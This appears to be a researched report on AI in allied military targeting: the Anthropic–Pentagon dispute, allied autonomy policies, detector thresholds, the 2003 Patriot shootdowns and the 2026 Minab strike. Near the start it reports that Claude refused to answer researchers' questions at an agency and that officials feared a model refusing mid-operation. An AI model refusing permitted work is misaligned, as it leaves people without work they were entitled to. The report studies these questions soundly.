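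On 24 February Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept the new term by 27 February, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days. These dates come from the court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

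Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for the company under the first statute, which concerns the risk that an adversary might compromise a system. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under the second. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that on 18 November the government opposed the request. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's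 Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it.

The government worried that a model might refuse to work mid-operation and cost lives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The company argued that the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials supported a rehearing and warned that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards.

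A commander can't plan around a supplier's private rules, and allies had no say in them. But a government that wants to be the only judge of how its forces use a model needs to be able to test it, and the department was losing testers when it demanded that role.

### What a new model does to old tests

On 1 May, after the dispute, the department expanded the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, Kane and Chaudhry report. This reduces its dependence on any single company and lets staff compare one model's answer with another's. It also gives the department much more to test. If each of the eight released a new model every four months, it would receive 24 a year, or one about every 15 days.

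If another language model replaced Claude in Maven, some earlier test results would still apply, such as the detection rates measured for the separate image-recognition software. But the new model may read the same intelligence report differently, omit a different detail or put the targets in a different order. A test of how often officers caught Claude's mistakes would therefore be weak evidence of how often they would catch the new model's.

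Replacing a detector causes a less obvious problem, because the same confidence score can mean different things in two models. Detections that score 0.80 might be right nine times in ten with the old model and seven times in ten with the new one. If staff leave the confidence threshold at 0.80, they would be accepting weaker evidence, though the screen would look the same. NATO controls updates to its own system, but allied officers in an American-led headquarters would have to work with the new model on an American timetable, after a contract dispute that had little to do with how accurately either model handles targets.

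### A targeting doctrine the public can't read

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The text is unclassified but unpublished. Bloomberg reviewed it and reported on it in June, in an article syndicated by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a human initiates actions. It envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

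The envisaged practice, in which an action goes ahead unless a person stops it, would be a large change to the authority threshold. Currently, nothing happens until a person acts, so a distracted officer delays a strike. Under the envisaged practice, the same distraction would let the strike proceed.

The document also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which it doesn't supply. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision came out of a multi-year process and pointed to new content on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement about the present and the chapter's description of a possible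 future can both be accurate.

The last public edition dates from 2018. Allied governments may have received the new one through official channels. Their parliaments and outside experts can still look up the ten American reservations to NATO's targeting doctrine, but they can't check what the United States now plans to do instead.

### Britain, Australia and France

Britain has gone further than many allies in turning principles into procedure. Its Ministry of Defence adopted ethical principles for AI in 2022, and in November 2024 it issued a directive, Joint Service Publication 936, which sets out who in the ministry must apply them. But the 2025 Strategic Defence Review set a target of 2027 for a "digital targeting web" that links sensors, commanders and weapons, so British project teams risk running out of time to follow the written process properly.

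Australia lacks guidance on AI-recommended targets, according to the article on The Cove. This gap is closer to the moment of decision, and slow, careful procurement in Australia cannot close it, because officers on deployment encounter the partner's software on the day they arrive.

France's trial of its own system, Arcadia, will probably take longer than buying Maven would, but French testers can examine Arcadia without asking another government for access.

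### The case for speed

Soldiers also die when weapons arrive late. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, and soldiers waiting for a counter-drone weapon must face drones without it. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's approvals for such weapons as historically lengthy. An enemy may also be more willing to attack if it expects allied forces to need a year to answer a new weapon. When Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." By December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm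 up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Many of the old barriers caused delay but gave little protection. American security accreditation is slow and covers one fixed version of the software, so a model that changes every few months may be obsolete before officials finish their review. One part of the military is supposed to accept another's accreditation, but it often repeats the whole review. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who want much more testing, say the removal of such barriers is long overdue.

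Older methods also kill people by mistake. After an American strike on an Iranian school, the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a discrete AI error. Better software might have flagged the building, and targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public maps could catch such anomalies. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that a shrinking department that holds back on AI could end up with too few people for the old methods and without the tools for new ones.

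Finally, forces learn by using systems in real headquarters, where interruptions, missing data and pressure from commanders create conditions that no laboratory can reproduce. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend taking decision support systems into command centres during real operations and pairing operators with software engineers, so that problems can be fixed quickly. A force that starts carefully and keeps improving its systems may learn more than one that waits for a perfect test.

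These arguments make a strong case against waiting but a weaker one against testing. People learn from using a system only if they find out whether it was right. The crew of a counter-drone gun can see whether the drone fell, but an analyst who nominates a building as a target may never learn who was inside. Destroying the building can still look like a success on every measure of speed and use. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco seem to recognise this, because they also ask for data and evaluation teams at the major commands.

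### Which checks can be shorter?

Most of the time that is easy to save is spent waiting or repeating work. Kane and Chaudhry would give fast-changing models provisional security accreditation, backed by continuous monitoring, but would keep a separate test of whether the system does what its supplier claims. Lawyers can start while engineers are still building, and when a new version arrives, they can concentrate on what changed. Operators who know the old version can train mainly on the differences. Monitoring starts after deployment, so cutting it saves money but does not bring the fielding date forward.

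Accuracy tests need a minimum number of cases. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms in 30 test cases. If its actual false-alarm rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is nearly 10%. Testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 10%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, they need about 300 cases without a false alarm. A computer can run 300 cases in minutes if somebody has already collected and labelled the footage, so preparing test data in advance saves a lot of time without weakening the test.

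Tests of people are harder to speed up. If officers in a realistic exercise spend five minutes on each suggestion, 300 suggestions take 25 hours. Telling the officers to go faster would change what the testers want to measure, unless they would have to work at that speed in the real operation. A 30-day target could leave time for this work if staff, data and an exercise were ready when the model arrived, but very little if the testers must first find all three.

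It makes sense to let the deadline depend on the use. A new model could start searching manuals within days, then summarise intelligence, and begin to rank targets only after a test with the people who will rely on it. If it fails, the older model can keep ranking them.

Some safeguards take almost no time. Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules don't cover target selection, but a similar record attached to each target nomination would give an ally part of what Major General Lynch wants to know before a country relies on another's intelligence.

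## How do allies' rules differ, and whose apply in a joint operation?

An ally could use a record of the model behind a target nomination to trace where the nomination came from, but not to determine whose rules decide what happens next. It is usually clear whose rules apply to the strike itself, because the state that supplies the weapon applies its own law, caveats and requirements for human approval. It is much less clear who controls the software settings that determine which targets reach that state, or whose rules cover a weapon that one country owns and another operates.

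### What the national policies require

American policy on autonomous weapons is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force with a weapon, but a person doesn't have to approve each target. Official guidance describes the standard as deliberately flexible, according to *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026). When the department issued the current version, an official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

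The directive is stricter about procedure. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. If the algorithms, targets or operating environment later change enough to take the weapon outside its original approval, it needs a new review. Some defensive weapons can skip this senior review, including those that protect bases and crewed vehicles from "time-critical or saturation attacks". An operator must supervise them, and they may select only equipment as targets, not people.

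The directive binds only organisations within the department, so an ally that buys an American weapon uses it under its own rules. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it appears not to cover software that nominates a building as a target and leaves the decision to a person. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses the idea of treating a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, but that would require a new definition.

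The wording may also be about to change, so an ally that trains its officers on the 2023 text may soon be teaching them an old policy. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and his memorandum also requires a review every year, as CSIS notes. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update would pose to American troops, allies and partners. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit those risks if the revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' use of their own judgement. He objected to the "compressed" timetable, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has meanwhile approved its own rules. The update was still pending in late July, and it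 is not publicly clear whether the department met its September deadline.

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, as quoted by The Cove, calls for "appropriate human oversight". It covers defence AI in general, including decision support software as well as weapons. A wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control", to be achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". Oktenli writes that the United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", although NATO expert bodies have used it. The two countries' positions are closer than this dispute suggests, because the British "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels". British project teams have to work out how much human involvement each use needs, and two teams could reach different answers.

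Australia's policy of March 2026 requires AI to be lawful, to follow values-based principles and to have proportionate controls, but it does not close the gap over AI-recommended targets. In its published doctrine, Australia has not chosen between its partners' wordings, and it did not join the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in September 2025. It has co-sponsored papers with the United States and Britain in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, so its diplomacy is closer to theirs.

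Germany's governing parties took a firmer position in their 2021 coalition agreement, which, as Oktenli summarises it, rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to seek an international ban. A coalition agreement is a political programme, and that coalition broke up in late 2024, so the text can't establish what Germany would permit today. The word "entirely" also leaves it unclear whether the agreement would accept a weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches with a stop button. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, so two governments can reject them and still disagree about which weapons they have rejected.

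French policy is harder to compare. Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, find that France presents military AI as a way to fight effectively, protect its forces and comply with the law of war. None of these aims determines when a person must approve a strike. Grantland and colleagues also warn of the risks of relying too much on decision support where standards for testing and oversight are unclear.

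The Cove describes the American, British and NATO wordings as "siblings", which seems right. An officer who read only the key phrases would struggle to predict where two allies would disagree. The disagreements come from each state's legal obligations, its rules on human approval, and its software settings.

### Differences in law

A commander can't waive a legal obligation for the sake of coalition unity. Australia, Britain, France and Germany are all parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. Article 36 of the treaty requires them to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are legal. The United States is not a party and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

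This difference could matter whenever a supplier changes a model. The Cove notes that lawyers are still debating whether decision support software needs a new legal review after someone retrains or replaces its model. If it does, an Australian headquarters might have to wait for that review while an American one carries on with the same update.

These states still share a large body of law. Distinction, proportionality and precautions bind them all through customary law, whatever treaties they have joined. The Cove names Additional Protocol I as part of the common standard, but only the parts that are customary law bind the United States. The American reservation about objects in doubtful use is a narrow disagreement, though it could determine whether a particular warehouse is attacked.

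The country where forces are based may add its own limits. Lin-Greenberg suggests that Germany or South Korea might oppose an ally's use of AI-enabled lethal weapons on its territory. In a survey he cites, 72% of Germans and 74% of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. Such public opposition could lead a government to restrict what a partner may do from its bases.

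### Differences in who must approve

States that obey the same law can still require different levels of authorisation for an engagement. Oktenli imagines three allies on one network. The first requires a person to authorise every engagement. The second lets a weapon engage on its own inside an area commanders have approved in advance. The third treats the same action as routine self-defence, which needs no specific authorisation. If an unidentified drone approaches, the three could respond differently and all act lawfully. The first ally's weapon doesn't fire until an officer authorises it, the second's fires if the drone is inside the approved area, and the third's fires whether or not the drone is inside it.

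In *AI on the Frontline* (2025), Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, describes a milder version, an imagined exercise in which two allied teams watch the same surveillance feed. One team fires as soon as the system recommends it, while the other waits for human review. Kreps writes that this would delay the strike, duplicate surveillance and waste fuel. She adds that individual habits can have the same effect, because some operators act on the software's output to save time and others insist on checking even high-confidence results. A written policy would not reveal that difference.

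### Differences in how sure the software must be

Kreps also reports that NATO officials at Naval Air Station Sigonella in Sicily have acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules to the AI-enabled systems they are deploying. As a result, allies may interpret the same data differently. This is the most direct account of the problem, but it is thin evidence. Kreps names no states or systems and gives no figures, so the account doesn't show how large the differences are.

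An invented example shows how much allies' results could differ. Two allies search an area that contains 1,000 objects, 20 of them military. Ally A sets its software to miss as little as possible, and it finds 95% of the military objects but wrongly flags 2% of the others. Ally B sets its own to avoid false alarms, and it finds 80% of the military objects and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others.

| | Ally A | Ally B |
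|---|---|---|
| Military objects nominated | 19 | 16 |
| Military objects missed | 1 | 4 |
| Other objects nominated | about 20 | about 2 |
| Total nominations | about 39 | about 18 |
| Share of nominations that are correct | about 49% | about 89% |

Both settings can be sensible. If the military objects are missile launchers and a nomination only sends a drone for a closer look, A's false alarms waste some flying time, while the four launchers B misses could kill people. If nominations go onto a strike list, A's setting is far more dangerous.

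Problems start when both allies' nominations appear on one shared screen under the label "AI-nominated target". An officer from B is used to that label meaning a target that is right about nine times in ten, but nominations from A's software are right only about half the time.

Some of the markers are even less reliable. Suppose both allies run the same model on the same images and differ only in the threshold. Every marker that passes B's threshold also passes A's lower one, so the screen shows A's 39 markers. B's setting would have hidden 21 of them, and only 3 of those 21 are military. An officer from B who trusts these extra markers as much as usual will expect nine in ten to be right, when only about one in seven is.

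Human approval reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. If officers in both countries catch four out of five false nominations and never reject a real target, about 4 of the 23 targets approved under A's setting would still be wrong, or 17%. Under B's setting, fewer than 1 of the 16 approved targets would be wrong, or about 2%. Even with identical rules on human approval and equally careful officers, the share of approved targets that are false would be about seven times as high for A as for B.

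### Less time to agree

Allies could talk through many of these differences given enough time, but Lin-Greenberg argued in 2020 that AI will leave them less. Allies bargain over the use of force because each government has its own interests, voters and tolerance for risk. Bargaining can be slow even when they broadly agree, and NATO members clashed openly over Suez in 1956 and Iraq in 2003. AI speeds up the events they are bargaining about without reducing the number of governments that have a say.

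He gives the example of software that detects an enemy preparing to move missile launchers out of their garrison. Allied leaders may disagree about whether to strike, but the launchers will be much harder to find once they disperse. Commanders at lower levels would face the same problem with smaller targets. An enemy using AI could attack faster and more often, which could leave the allies even less time to decide.

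Allies may also disagree about whether to trust the software. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 13% of people in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 21% in Canada, 25% in the United States and 43% in Turkey. These figures describe the general public several years ago, so they are weak evidence of how officers would behave today. The concern is still reasonable, because a government that doubts the software's warning will want to spend longer checking it.

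His evidence for faster targeting is better than his evidence for failed negotiations. In an American exercise, a space sensor spotted a simulated enemy ship, the network sent another sensor to look at it, and AI chose a nearby destroyer to attack it. As he describes it, no other government had to approve the attack.

AI can also give allies more time. If the launchers will leave at 06:00 and analysts would have noticed the preparations at 05:30, software that detects them at 04:30 gives governments 90 minutes to talk instead of 30. The time shrinks when the enemy moves faster, when software finds a target that will soon disappear, or when one partner wants to act as soon as the alert arrives. Lin-Greenberg thinks allies can overcome the problem and notes that they have coped with short timelines before, but he expects coalitions to have more trouble than formal alliances.

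### Whose threshold governs?

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, starts from a situation in which there is no time to negotiate. He argues that NATO has standardised its machines so that they can work together, but has not settled the authority under which they act. NATO's common principles call for accountability without setting thresholds. If two allies with different thresholds operate the same autonomous kill chain, the governing threshold could be that of the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors found the target, or the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold. Oktenli argues that nobody has designated one of these in advance.

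In Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), Oktenli warns that an ally's autonomous weapon could draw the United States into an escalation it never chose. He also fears that a cautious ally could discover after a strike that it had taken part in something its own rules forbid. An enemy could also test which allies' machines respond to a provocation and which hold fire, and so learn where the coalition hesitates. Oktenli cites no case in which any of this has happened, and he accepts that it is "not yet a live crisis".

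Coalitions already use commanders, caveats and national vetoes to handle differences between allies' rules. In deliberate targeting, these largely work, because each state has time to refuse a strike by its own forces. If state A may strike a warehouse and state B may not, A's aircraft can carry out the mission or the commander can drop it. The strictest ally controls its own weapons but not what the other allies do. The Australian commander in The Cove's account had only 90 seconds but could still have refused to authorise the strike.

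Oktenli answers that machine-speed weapons leave no room for the commander's decision, which is partly right. Suppose ten attack drones fly at 50 metres a second towards an allied base whose radar detects them 3 kilometres away. They will arrive in 60 seconds. If an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach its target, the defenders have 45 seconds to decide about all ten, or 4.5 seconds for each. If one officer had to approve every shot, some of the drones would probably get through.

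But a commander can decide before the attack, by ordering the base's guns to engage any drone inside a certain area while an operator watches. Each state can also decide beforehand whether its guns may take part. The human decision then covers a whole class of targets. This works well if the attack resembles the one the planners had in mind. It works less well if a friendly aircraft enters the area, or if two states have agreed to "defend the base" but disagree about whether a drone circling outside the fence counts as an attack, because there would be no time to ask for a new decision.

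Sharing weapons creates a further difficulty, because the rule that each state controls its own weapons works only if the owner and the operator come from the same country. Global Security Review reports that exercises under AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, have shown that the three navies can control one another's autonomous vessels and other systems. If a British officer directs an armed Australian drone boat towards a target that an American sensor found, Australia supplies the weapon but Britain uses it. The countries can agree in advance whose rules apply, and they would be unwise to start a joint operation with armed systems without doing so.

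The reply is weakest against settings hidden in software, where speed makes little difference. B's representative may have a full day to examine a nomination and still not know that A's threshold produced it. The representative can still veto the nomination, but would be deciding on false assumptions about the evidence. A veto also can't help with omissions. If the coalition adopts B's setting, an officer from A can't object to the absence of three launchers that A's own setting would have shown.

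Two standards can therefore apply at once in the Australian commander's case. Australian law and rules of engagement govern the decision to strike, while the partner sets how much evidence makes something a candidate for attack.

B could try to close this gap with an ordinary caveat declaring that its aircraft will strike only targets that pass its own threshold. In the example, this would remove 21 of the 39 markers from its pilots' list. To apply the caveat, B's staff would need the score behind each marker, the model that produced it, and test results showing what that score means where they are fighting.

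## What is the evidence that hasty or unclear use of automation harms coalitions?

A government is unlikely to delay an operation over a partner's software settings unless it believes they can get people killed. The best evidence that they can comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American air defences shot down a British aircraft and, less than two weeks later, an American one. Their software followed rules written by engineers, whereas most of the AI that allies now use learns from data. The British case is still the closest precedent, because an American crew followed its software's recommendation to fire and killed two British airmen.

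### How a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at hostile ones. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's Board of Inquiry, describes how a Patriot battery fired on a friendly aircraft. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just started to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles detected it. The symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, heading straight at them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the missile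 they launched killed both airmen.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. The Board found much more wrong with the rules and system settings than with the crew's actions. Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and a descending Tornado with a silent transponder met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat from Iraq. Like a confidence threshold, the criteria determined which objects the system would wrongly show the crew as threats.

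The transponder was silent because of a fault on the British side. Ground crew had found it working before take-off, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit display did not show. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. A power failure might also have prevented a reply to those codes, but the Board still counted their absence as a contributory factor.

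The battery was also in action before its communications equipment had arrived from the United States, which is the clearest sign of haste in the case. Without that equipment, it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board believed that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training concentrated on generic threats and taught them too little about Iraqi weapons or how to recognise a false alarm. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A person decided to fire, but had little time, little outside information and training that favoured agreeing with the screen.

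All of this happened despite good relations at the top. The command arrangements followed standard allied and British doctrine, British officers held senior posts in the American-led headquarters, and liaison staff worked at several levels. But the people who drew up the route back to base had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach.

The two countries emphasised different causes in their public explanations. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, said that the transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), the junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Board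 listed eight contributory factors, five of them about Patriot's settings, rules, training and operation. The Board also asked British liaison officers at CENTCOM to follow up on what the Americans did about their side of the problem, which Britain could not fix itself.

### The loss of a US Navy jet

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the second shootdown. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing would launch until somebody made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode,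 so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

CENTCOM gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this version, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. CENTCOM said nobody would be disciplined, while Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Both could be true if the Army did not act on the recommendation.

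The two accounts point to different dangers. If Hawley is right, commanders introduced a safeguard in a hurry and an officer did not know or remember how it worked, so an ordinary order had the effect of an order to fire. If CENTCOM is right, operators took agreement between two batteries of the same type as confirmation. Giving every ally a common AI model carries the same risk. Neither account shows a problem between allies, since everyone involved was American.

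### Why the system suited a different war

The Army sent Patriot to defend against ballistic missiles, and it engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. None of them caused any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, called this a substantial success. But the coalition also flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The Board estimated that Patriot batteries had possibly millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If they made two million observations, software that misclassified one in a million would produce two false targets.

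According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and afterward the Army came to rely on it while reducing crews' experience and training. Hawley described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. A procedure designed for one war had passed into another without proper review. This resembles inherited practice, though the procedure passed between American systems rather than between allies.

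### What changed after 2003

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that units often have too little time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is approaching, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

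The Army accepted that the Patriot software could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews how to question a classification. Britain's reviewers called for every aircraft to check its identification friend or foe (IFF) system with a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning of every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Fourteen years later, Hawley thought training was still too short and that the Army moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

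Hawley wants crews to learn from hard cases when to trust the system. He does not conclude that people should approve every shot. They could not keep up in a large missile attack, and a crew that trusts the system too little could also get people killed.

The Tornado case is strong evidence that one ally's settings can kill another ally's people. It is weaker evidence about the risks of adopting an ally's practices, because the RAF had not adopted Patriot's settings. Its crew flew into an area where an American battery was using them. Patriot also differs from a detector that has learned its criteria from thousands of images, because engineers could read and tighten Patriot's criteria more directly. But rare targets, broad settings, isolated crews and training that encourages trust in the system can cause problems with both kinds of software.

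### AI in the 2026 campaign against Iran

The American campaign that began on 28 February 2026 is the largest known use of AI in targeting. In May, Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that American forces had used AI more than in any earlier conflict. His sources said that tools such as Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. The New York Times (2026) described a more limited role, in which Claude worked with the Maven Smart System and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not create targets itself.

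Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the 2025 bombing campaign against Iran, told an audience at Vanderbilt University that CENTCOM had built a system able to handle "over a thousand targets every 24 hours" and that his successor was using it against Iran. His remark does not independently confirm the first-day figure, because he was describing the capacity of a system he had helped to create.

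Reports put the whole campaign at about 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. If this and the first-day figure are both right, the first day was about three times as busy as the average, though the comparison is rough because one target can take several strikes. Neither figure shows how many targets came from AI, how long anybody spent checking them, or how many were wrong. Together they show that the pace was high, but not that it caused more mistakes than a slower campaign would have made.

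### The school in Minab

On the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hindustan Times' account of the Pentagon's investigation says 123 children were killed, a UN-backed fact-finding mission puts the toll at more than 150 people, and Iranian state media reported at least 168 children killed.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, explains how it became a target. American intelligence databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. For years, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main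 targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both that database and its replacement, and that the move to the replacement was late.

Officials' accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that human error, not new technology, was probably the cause. In September, officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to Bloomberg said that some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise the targets.

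These accounts can fit together. An outdated record put the school at risk, and staff may then have missed the error because they thought the software would catch it. Palantir denies that it is responsible for the data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the error, Hindustan Times reports. If both Palantir and the officials are right, staff expected the software to do a check that its supplier had never promised. After the strike became public, the company built tools to look for such inconsistencies, according to a source Bloomberg cited. This sensible improvement suggests that users did not have those tools on the first day.

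A more serious possibility is that Maven proposed the school as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes this claim to Bloomberg, but EconoTimes is a weak source for it and illustrated the article with an AI-generated picture of the ruined school. The New Indian Express is more careful, and concludes that the available reporting does not show an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

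The investigation that could answer these questions was still unpublished in late October. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the Pentagon opened it in March, after a preliminary assessment suggested that an American missile had hit the school. A general from outside CENTCOM led the inquiry. Egypt Independent (2026) reports that, according to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version in April and CENTCOM has held it since. A US official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to look further into failures going back years. But the Associated Press (2026) quotes an official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck.

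The public still doesn't know whether Maven ranked the site, what it displayed about the site, who reviewed the entry, or how long the review took. Without those details, nobody outside the inquiry can say whether the strike would have happened without AI. The database error predated the war, and staff working from paper lists could have made the same mistake. But if the officials are right, the strike involved the time pressure and misplaced trust that critics of hurried fielding had warned about.

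### What allies had to do with it

The published accounts of Minab describe American data, American staff and an American decision, so they are evidence about how a national force uses AI under pressure, and only indirectly about coalitions. They still matter to NATO because its headquarters use a version of the same software and its intelligence database derives mainly from an American one. An outdated entry could reach an allied planner by that route, and the planner might make the same assumption about what the software checks. None of these accounts describes the school's entry reaching an allied planner this way.

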